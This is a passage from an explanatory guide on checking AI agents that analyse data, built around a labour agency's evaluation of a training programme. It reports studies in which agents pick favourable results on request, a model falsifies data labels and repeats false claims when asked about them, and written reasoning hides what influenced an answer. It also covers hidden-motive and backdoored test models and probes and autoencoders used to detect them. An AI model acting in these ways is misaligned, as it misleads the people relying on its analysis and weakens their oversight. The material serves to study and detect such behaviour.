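The official then changes the most important assumptions one at a time and reruns the analysis. Editing the saved code is better than asking the agent to start again, because a fresh run may change other choices. The data cannot supply alternatives to some assumptions. For example, nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without the programme, but the official can try a lower figure and see how the result changes.

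Finally, the official records each result and the person who accepted or rejected the assumption. For the twelve-page report, which gave a gain of $1,000, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Change | New estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 leavers can be left out | Count everyone who enrolled | -$600 | Head of the agency rejects the assumption |
| Without training, trainees would have earned as much as the comparison group | They would have earned $1,000 less | +$2,000 | Official accepts it for now and looks for earlier pay records |
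| People reported their pay accurately | Use state earnings records | +$900 | Official accepts it |

Changing one assumption at a time can miss their combined effect. If the official includes the leavers and assumes that trainees would have earned $1,000 less than the comparison group without the course, the estimate becomes a gain of $400. With the leavers included, the programme appears to help only if its participants would otherwise have averaged less than $19,400. The official can look for evidence of what they would have earned, such as both groups' earnings before the course.

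The routine's main weakness is that an AI-made list may omit the assumption that matters. Two participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suspected omissions when an agent listed few assumptions or none. A long list can also be incomplete, but people are less likely to suspect it.

Comparing two lists of assumptions gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose the agent lists ten assumptions and the official lists six, and four appear on both lists. The agent has found two thirds of the official's assumptions. If it has also found two thirds of all the assumptions, there are about 15. The two lists together contain 12, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because obvious assumptions tend to appear on both lists and make each look more complete than it is. The estimate is also useless if the official has read the agent's list first.

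The official can also look for assumptions without relying on anyone's list, for example by counting the people at each stage of the analysis, which takes a few minutes. If 1,000 people enrolled and the final comparison includes 600, somebody has to explain what happened to the other 400.

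## Choosing a method when several are defensible

Putting the 400 leavers back into the labour agency's analysis corrects a bad assumption, but the official still has to choose how to estimate the effect of enrolling. The official could measure pay one year after enrolment or two. More than one comparison group may be suitable, and a careful evaluator might use any of several statistical models. An official with no preference will probably adopt the agent's, as most analysts in Anthropic's farm trial did. It helps to know how much the estimate depends on these choices before making them.

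### Same data, different answers

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE*, the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, so the estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than those for lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high.

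Researchers call this a many-analyst study. A 2022 study of this kind had 73 teams examine whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and their estimates also varied widely. The choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6 percent of the variation. Such studies take months or years to coordinate, so few fields have them.

AI agents make the exercise easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three datasets: the football data, one on how AI help affects programmers' speed, and one on the link between television news and political views. The researchers fixed the estimand for each dataset but let the agents clean the data, choose control variables and pick a statistical model. A separate AI auditor passed 3,303 of the analyses, or 67 percent. Even among those, the agents disagreed about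 the direction of the effect of television news.

The agents also worked under five instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting results, one within normal practice and the other more aggressively. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive instruction than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the television data and 66 in the programming data. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made little difference by itself.

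Some of the variation is due to chance. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, ten times for each combination of prompt and settings. Runs with the same prompt and settings produced different estimates, even at the setting that should make a model's output most predictable. Most of the differences arose in data preparation, such as in how the code sorted records or treated missing names. The models had to write their code without seeing intermediate results, so agents that can check their work may vary less.

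Other choices follow habits unrelated to the question. In *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, the UK innovation foundation Nesta describes giving an agent a survey analysis. The agent always reported effects for individuals when staff asked for code in the language R, but effects for the population as a whole when they asked for Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the software packages popular in each language. An official who asked for Python because a colleague knows it would unknowingly have chosen which effect to estimate.

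### What an audit cannot see

The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues read the whole record of each run, including code and intermediate output, and rejected invented results and analyses of the wrong quantity. It failed more than half of the runs under the two instructions to seek support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of runs under the other instructions. Removing the failed runs narrowed the gap between instructions but did not close it.

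Even a very good auditor cannot tell from a single run whether the analysis was chosen for its result. Suppose one official plans an analysis, runs it once and reports the result. Another runs 20 analyses, including that one, and reports it because its result is the most favourable. Their code and reports are identical, so an auditor who sees only those must give both the same verdict.

Reading the agent's full record helps if the agent tried all 20 tests within one run, but not if the official started 20 separate runs and kept one record. If the programme had no effect and the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true chance is usually lower, but still well above the 5 percent a reader would assume. At the price Miao and colleagues paid per run, the whole search would cost about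 $34.

### How easily instructions steer an agent

Researchers disagree about how much pressure it takes to bias an agent. Miao and colleagues found that a short paragraph stating a belief about immigration was enough. In their records, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds. The gap grew as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when the agent picked one model to report. One important choice was whether to count the immigrants living in a country, which favoured negative conclusions, or those arriving, which favoured positive ones. Agents with the favourable belief counted arrivals more often.

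In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) got a different result with newer models and much the same data. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex 20 times each under each instruction. Telling the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy changed some of their methods but not their average estimates, and any change in their verdicts could have been due to chance.

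A direct request had a much larger effect on Claude Code. When the researchers asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who checked only those estimates would have missed most of the bias, which entered when Claude Code turned a mixed set of estimates into a yes-or-no verdict.

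The two teams' findings may differ partly because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single results that agents chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the results of all the models that an agent ran. That average can stay the same even if the agent becomes more selective about which result it emphasises.

How recent the model is seems to matter too. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues with the original prompts and corrected data. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with the hostile belief reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with the favourable belief reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

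But the newer agents still select results in other settings. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A test planned in advance would give a significant result in about 5 percent of such trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent. Whether an agent selects results also depends on the task. When Sonnet 5.5 was given data from a well-known study of minimum wages, it declined to lead with its most striking result, and the researchers found no sign that it was selecting.

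On this evidence, the official has less reason to worry about telling a current agent their opinion than about asking it for something impressive. Asking it to estimate how enrolling in the course affects earnings is safer than asking for the most interesting finding about the course.

### Planning the analysis first

The oldest remedy is to choose the method before seeing any results. Researchers who preregister a study file their plan where they cannot change it without others noticing. In its plan, the labour agency would specify the estimand, the year of pay, the comparison group, the statistical model, the treatment of missing records and which results would count as a success.

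Detailed instructions narrow the range of answers. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 football teams and let them depart from it, but the agents' estimates still clustered around the team's own. Nesta found a similar pattern when it asked an agent to combine official spreadsheets in which a definition had changed partway through. No run produced a comparable series when the instructions mentioned such changes only in general terms. Giving the year of the change raised the success rate to about 20 percent, and spelling out the new definition raised it to 100 percent.

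Fixing the estimand alone is not enough. All the agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues had the same estimand, and Miao and colleagues still found a gap between opposing beliefs after fixing it. The plan also has to cover the steps from the data to the estimate and the step from the estimate to the verdict.

A person should write the rule for that last step, because a rule gives little protection if the agent writes it after being told which answer to look for. Alizadeh and colleagues think that Claude Code changed its verdicts mainly by leaving out any rule for reaching them, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. When it was asked for supporting results, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule. But 18 of the 20 runs declared support, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

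Using an agent also involves choices that do not arise with a human analyst. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists such choices for research in which agents are the subjects, and many of them apply here too, including the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for retries. The agency should decide how many times it will run the agent and how it will combine the answers. Cui and Alexander recommend running the analysis several times independently and reporting the whole distribution of answers. The rest of the plan offers little protection if the official can repeat the analysis until one answer looks right.

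Plans can be wrong. In one analysis that Nesta reran, its staff had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. No agent reached that conclusion in any run, even when its estimates were almost identical to the staff's. A good plan therefore includes the conditions under which the agency would abandon the method, such as a large gap in pay between the two groups before the course began. If the agency has to change the plan later, it can record the change and report the results from both versions.

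When nobody knows enough to write a plan, the official can let the agent explore the records of a randomly chosen half of the people, then run the chosen analysis once on the other half. This removes the selection problem as long as nobody then tries another analysis on that second half. The margin of error is about 41 percent wider than it would be if the analysis used everyone's records.

### A small multiverse

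In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every reasonable version of the analysis and reports all the results. Suppose the head of the agency wants to know how enrolling affects pay, and considers the course worth its cost if it adds at least $500 a year. The official obtains pay records from before the course and for the two years after it. They can then compare people who enrolled with those who never did, as the agent did in its first report, or with those who applied after the course was full.

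There are three candidate models. The first compares average pay. The second adjusts that comparison for age, education and earlier pay. The third compares how much each group's pay has grown since before the course. Two years, two groups and three models give 12 estimates. The estimates are invented for illustration, and all of them count the leavers.

| Pay measured in | Compared with | Average pay | Adjusted pay | Growth in pay |
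|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Never enrolled | -$600 | -$100 | +$400 |
| First year | Applied too late | +$300 | +$200 | +$400 |
| Second year | Never enrolled | +$200 | +$700 | +$1,200 |
| Second year | Applied too late | +$900 | +$800 | +$1,000 |

Reporting only the $1,200 gain would make the course look like a clear success, and reporting only the $600 loss would make it look harmful. A reader who sees all 12 estimates can tell that ten are positive and that the median is $400.

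The table also shows where the disagreement comes from. First-year estimates average $100 and none reaches $500, while second-year estimates average $800 and five of the six exceed $500. Two people who disagree about whether the course works may therefore be disagreeing about how soon it should pay off, which no statistical model can settle.

The comparison group affects how much the estimate depends on the model. Changing the model moves the estimate by $1,000 in either year when trainees are compared with people who never enrolled, but by only $200 when they are compared with late applicants. This is because, according to the earlier pay records, before the course the trainees earned $1,000 less than the people who never enrolled but only $100 less than the late applicants. The official now has a reason to trust the late applicants more as a comparison group, and to drop the comparison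 of average pay with people who never enrolled. That would remove the -$600 estimate for a reason other than its being inconvenient.

These 12 estimates all describe the same trainees, so they shouldn't be counted as 12 independent results. Adding three more variants of the growth model would add positive results but no new evidence. Estimates can also agree because they share a bias. If the late applicants were less organised than the trainees, and would have earned less anyway, all six estimates that use them would be too high. Each estimate also has its own margin of error, which a full report should show.

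### Finding the choices

The official thought of three choices, but a real analysis contains many more. The ForkSCOPE system finds these choices in the code of analyses that people or agents have already carried out. It first separates the lines of each program that make an analytical decision from those that do not. A language model then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names. If one competent analyst could not make two of these decisions in the same program, the system treats them as alternatives and assigns them to the same fork, a point where analyses have to go different ways.

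The developers tried it on 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 of the original human ones. It found 317 forks. At most of them, either few analyses reached the fork or nearly all that did chose the same option, so the developers looked for forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and that divided them substantially. They measured the split by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of the options. An even split between two options gives 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. The developers set the threshold at 1.5, and 17 forks passed.

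An official could not review 317 choices but might manage 17. In the football data, the choice most closely associated with the verdict was the method used to calculate standard errors, a detail many readers would skip. This doesn't prove that the method caused the difference in verdicts, because analysts often make certain choices together.

The map varies somewhat by chance. Repeated runs on identical input found between about 281 and 317 forks, though two independent builds agreed on all the common ones. Because the map cost $804 to produce, it is better suited to questions that many people will analyse than to a single report from one agency. A written report cannot replace the code, because reports by AI analysts revealed only about 64 percent of the decisions that the system found in their code, and reports by human teams revealed about 53 percent.

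Adding alternatives doesn't always improve a multiverse. ForkSCOPE cites a warning by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytical "black hole". If half of the agency's estimates used an indefensible comparison group, the range would be wide and the agency would learn little from it about the course.

### How typical is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. It equals

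m = 2 × the smaller of two shares,

where one is the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one, and the other is the share with results at least as low. A p-value asks what would happen if the data changed and the analysis stayed the same. The m-value keeps the data and changes the analysis.

In the agency's example, only one of the 12 estimates is as high as $1,200, so its m-value is 2 × 1/12, or 0.17. That is the lowest value possible with 12 different results, so a small multiverse can't show that a result is very unusual. Miao and colleagues used 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, all of which had passed an AI review. Agents with favourable, hostile or neutral instructions had produced them for about $100. The range of the middle 95 percent of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95 percent confidence interval. For this question,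 the choice of method created more uncertainty than the limited number of people in the survey.

The researchers then looked up 897 results that human teams had reported from the same data. If these results had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5 percent would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5 percent did, including 40 percent of the statistically significant results. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but human teams' knowledge of good methods that the agents seldom tried would also produce it. However, about 80 percent of the human analyses used types of model that the agents had also used.

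The m-value depends heavily on which analyses are included in the set. Suppose the agency added a third comparison group that gave six estimates above $1,200. The m-value of the $1,200 result would rise from 0.17 to 0.78, although neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. Gunsilius and colleagues make this objection, and Miao and colleagues accept that the m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set. It is therefore of little use until someone has defended the choice of set. A low m-value also does not show that a result is wrong, since the best method may be uncommon.

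### Correcting for the agent's selection

Gunsilius and colleagues measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result looking good. This is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. Their method doesn't need a list of reasonable analyses.

The procedure starts from the agent's final code and the p-value it reported, p. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the code on each. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value no higher than p, and unfavourable ones. They then give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often each copy chooses the same analysis again. If this happens in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

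p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If an agent chooses the analysis equally often in both cases, a₁ = a₀ and the formula leaves the p-value unchanged. If it chooses the analysis mostly when the result looks good, a₁ is larger than a₀ and the formula raises the p-value.

In one test, researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to find the most compelling result on immigration and welfare for a think tank. The model tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123). Fresh copies of the model chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The formula then gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.030. The result was still statistically significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the model had reported. The result's m-value was 0.23, which is unremarkable. A result can therefore be typical of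 what other analysts would find and still have been reported because it looked good.

On a simulated employment programme that had no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. It required 640 fresh runs for each analysis. In 19 of 99 cases, none of these runs used the original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a correction and treated the result as not significant.

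The corrected test also misses real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a true effect on employment, a test planned in advance detected it 79 percent of the time and the corrected test about 50 percent, using 240 runs. With a larger effect, the figures were 99 and 88 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of planning, because the planned test used an outcome that the researchers knew the programme affected. Still, an agency that knows which outcome it cares about would do better to plan the test than to let the agent search and correct for the search afterwards.

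The method also requires that the agent describe truthfully what it did, that its habits of selection be similar in smaller samples, and that the official write the prompt without looking at the results. If the official rewords the request and tries again after a disappointing answer, the official is doing the selecting, and rerunning the agent will not reveal it.

Agents sometimes try to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they tried, but they do so inconsistently. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses. Rerunning the agent gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials with no effect, the four agents gave a corrected p-value in the opening of their reports for only 7 to 25 percent of their significant findings.

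### What people still have to decide

All these tools depend on choices somebody has already made. Rerunning the agent can correct a p-value for hours worked, but the head of the agency may not care about that outcome. A multiverse needs a list of reasonable analyses, and any flaws in that list also affect the m-value.

The head of the agency chooses the question and the outcome, as with the other choices of values. Choosing the second year over the first means accepting that trainees may wait longer to benefit. Deciding which analyses are reasonable takes more technical knowledge, so the official can do it, preferably with an outside evaluator who has not seen the estimates. For each option on the list, the official should write one sentence on why a competent critic would accept it. An agent can propose options, including ones the official has missed, but should not decide which to leave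 out.

To help keep these choices fair, ForkSCOPE shows users which forks are associated with different outcomes, but not which option favours which result. Users can pick a defensible option at each fork before comparing the resulting analysis with others. Its developers have not yet studied how well this works with real users. The agency can do something similar by agreeing its list before filling in the column of estimates. If the head of the agency has already seen that the course passes the $500 mark only in the second year, it is too late to choose the year blind, and the report should give the results for both years.

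## What an AI's explanation of its reasoning can show

Suppose the labour agency's official finds the line of code that dropped the 400 leavers and asks the agent why it wrote that line. The agent answers that people who left early never received the full training, so including them would have understated the training's effect. This answer is sensible and may be true, but the agent came up with it after writing the code, and could probably have given an equally sensible reason for including the leavers.

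By now the official may have three pieces of evidence of differing quality: a record of the agent's actions, the chain of thought it wrote while working, and this later explanation.

### Records, working and later explanations

A record of actions contains the code the agent ran, the searches it made, its other tool calls, and the results. The software around the model saves these as the agent works, so the record does not depend on the model's own account. The record is good evidence of what the agent did, even where the agent's prose contradicts its code.

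Anyone who doubts a figure can also rerun the code, without trusting the agent or the official. Searches are harder to repeat because web pages change, so the agency should keep copies of the pages the agent used. But these records don't show why the agent made the choices it did.

A chain of thought may help with that. The model writes it before the answer and continues from it, so the text can influence the result. If it includes a remark that the leavers look worse off than the others, the official has learned something useful. The absence of such a remark means much less, because the model may not have written down everything that affected its choice. Many users also don't see the full text. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product may hide it, show a smaller model's summary of it, or display only a label such as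 "analysing".

An explanation written afterwards is the weakest of the three, since it may have played no part in the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked about its work, it sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them. Comparing the labels with the data would have revealed the problem even when the model's answers did not.

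### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. Nobody can look that up, so researchers alter something and observe how the answer and the explanation change.

One method is to insert a cue. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with a note that a professor favours a particular wrong option. In 30 cases it switches to the professor's option, and in 12 of those its written reasoning mentions the professor. The model has disclosed the cue in 40 percent of the cases where the cue seemed to change its answer. However, *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, warns that a model can give different answers to identical requests. A few of the 30 answers might have switched without the note, so researchers need to run both versions many times. The immigration experiment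 by Miao and colleagues was in effect a cue test, with the paragraph of opinion as the cue.

Researchers can also insert a mistake into the model's reasoning or cut it short, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed or removed. Anthropic published experiments of this kind in July 2023.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

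- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. A cue test can reveal this.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers look for this by altering or removing the text.
- The words carry a hidden code. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the model's answers worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

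*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, a paper from January 2024, found that whether a model's explanation accurately reflected its reasoning depended so heavily on the model and the task that people could not generally trust such explanations. Models trained to reason in writing before answering raised hopes of more accurate explanations, but Anthropic reported in April 2025 that these models did not always describe their reasoning accurately either.

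Cue tests then became less useful, because they only work on a model that is misled by the cue, and better models are misled by fewer of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations" of whether reasoning was faithful.

### Measurements on newer models

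Mayne and colleagues therefore tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other AI models then predict its judgement of a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

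(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that comes from the explanation. If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11 and 37 percent. Their explanations were also more helpful than those written by other models that gave the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

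But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The scores come from yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, so they don't show how often an agent gives the real reason for a choice in a long analysis. They do suggest that the agent's answer to the official is some evidence of its real reason, though not enough to rely on.

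More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. At most chain-of-thought lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less before answering, and sometimes little or nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

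A gap remained in health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the reasoning always reveals more about such influence than the final answer.

An agency that wanted the product with the most faithful reasoning would have little evidence to base its choice on. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness. The companies also measure unfaithfulness in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

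### Reasoning that the task requires

Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation before producing each piece of text. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person does in long division. Readers can then see part of what the answer depends on. If the model can reach the answer immediately, the accompanying text could be a plausible story that had no effect on the answer.

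*Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure how much models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people a little over three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every year for six years, and the paper's median projection was that it could pass 25 minutes by 2030.

Astra may be there already. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can handle without writing anything down has increased about tenfold. If the starting point was close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, Astra can now handle half-hour tasks this way.

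This matters for the labour agency because many of the choices that decide a result are quick to make. An analyst could decide in seconds to keep only the people who finished the course. An agent can make that decision without writing out any reasoning, so the reason it gives may not be the real one. Combining several years of pay files takes many more steps, but the official can check that part of the work most easily from the code. The chain of thought is therefore likely to be least informative about some of the choices the official most needs to understand.

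The official can reduce the problem by making the agent save its results after each step and start the next step from the saved file. If one file lists 1,000 people and the next lists 600, the files are evidence that the agent decided to leave people out, whatever it wrote about that decision.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, so that they don't have to rely on the model's words at all.

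A simple tool for this is a probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a July 2026 paper, describes as a freshly fitted linear decoder. To build one, researchers might collect activations from a model as it reads thousands of statements that they know to be true or false. They then find weights w and a constant b such that

w · h + b

is usually positive when the activation h comes from a false statement and negative when it comes from a true one. If this also works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when models with a hidden, deliberately implanted behaviour were about to act dangerously. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

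Researchers can also look for features, patterns in the activations that seem to correspond to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns many patterns and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. A person or another AI model then names each pattern after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training does not reward patterns for being meaningful. A name can also fit well because it describes something that usually occurs alongside the real concept.

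Researchers can test whether a feature inside a model affects its answer by changing that feature. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", their explanation would have been wrong. Few explanations of AI behaviour are tested this directly, but the test took a great deal of work for a single question. The researchers also identified the features in a substitute model built to imitate the original, although the original itself gave the changed answer.

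### Putting internal activity into words

Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that uses two modified copies of a model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

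The method has found things that the models' own text did not mention. On a popular set of coding problems, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised 26 percent of the problems as tests. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and gave it to an automated auditor. The auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 percent without them. In another case, relayed by Šekrst and Geld, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions attributed this to a stored answer, and a separate method confirmed it. An official would want to know if an agent had ignored a tool's output in this way while processing a pay file.

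Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and it looks for other evidence before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld object more fundamentally that the training only checks whether a description identifies an activation. A description could be good enough to rebuild an activation but wrong about what the activation does, just as a passport number identifies a traveller without showing why they are travelling. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October 2026 paper, cites a result by Chalnev that supports their objection. Descriptions from a similar tool could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations than the descriptions were.

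The tools have been particularly bad at identifying causes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed a small open model 30 questions with the right answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. They then had another model try to infer this from a description of the activations. Their improvements to the method helped with most other tasks but not with this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances.

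*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read activations, including this one. An AI predictor saw a conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. When the change did alter the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language descriptions in only 0.6 percent of cases.

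Another approach trains models to report habits they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a small add-on that does this and tested it on 56 models trained to hide a behaviour. An investigating agent found the behaviour 59 percent of the time with the add-on, compared with 53 percent using the next-best method. In another model, trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, the add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim behind them. The add-on also raises false alarms, and even with a correct report of a habit, the official could not tell whether that habit explains a particular line of code.

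### What the official can use today

An ordinary reviewer cannot use most of these methods, because they require access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial AI systems normally don't have. Anthropic has released a public demonstration, but it works on open models, so the agency could not use it to explain what its commercial agent did.

The official can, however, change the request and run it again to see what affects the answer. Karvonen and colleagues did this with the open model Gemma-3-27B, which they asked to explain a short program containing a function that picks random numbers. The model gave the function's range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This test showed that the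 names had caused the error, and it required no access to the model's internal activity.

An automated investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2. Another one examined why a model had replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to the language MATLAB. The model had a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB, but not in two other languages. Reading the chain of thought might not have revealed such causes. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same process on models that reason in writing, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the reasoning.

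The labour agency's official could test the agent's explanation in the same way. Suppose the official suspects that the agent dropped the leavers because a column in the enrolment file is headed "completed". The official could run the analysis ten times with that heading and ten times with a neutral one, starting a new session each time. If the agent drops the leavers nine times with the original heading and twice with the neutral one, the heading almost certainly affects that choice, even if the agent never mentions it.

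A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own, and removing one would then change nothing. The official can put the leavers back without knowing why the agent dropped them. But the cause matters more if the agency plans to use the agent for its next evaluation, where the same heading could cause the same error.

### How readers respond to visible reasoning

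Even unfaithful reasoning can be persuasive. Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought makes an AI system look like a person thinking a problem through. People who also believe that AI is more capable than they are may then think they should defer to its conclusions. Their November 2026 paper is a conceptual argument, and they did not test it on people.

Most of the cited studies are about medicine. In one, many participants failed to notice when explanations contradicted each other. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some decided that "the model must know something I don't". Another study compared explanations for diagnosing skin conditions. Lay participants who saw them became more inclined to follow the AI system uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. More generally, explanations have tended to change how much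 weight clinicians give AI advice without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad.

Much of this research concerns other kinds of explanation, so the effect of chains of thought is plausible but largely unmeasured. The results for physicians suggest that deference depends on the reader. The official knows little about programme evaluation and is probably closer to the lay participants. Experts can also be influenced, though, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial later justified their choices with the agent's arguments.

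Better faithfulness would not solve this problem. If the agent really did drop the leavers because they never received the full training, its explanation would be faithful, but the comparison would still be misleading. Lack and colleagues make the same point about incorrect medical advice, and conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking AI systems for their reasons. That is good advice for people who will only read the explanation, but people who plan to test it can save a lot of time by asking, especially if they have already looked at the code and formed their own view.

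### Explaining or verifying

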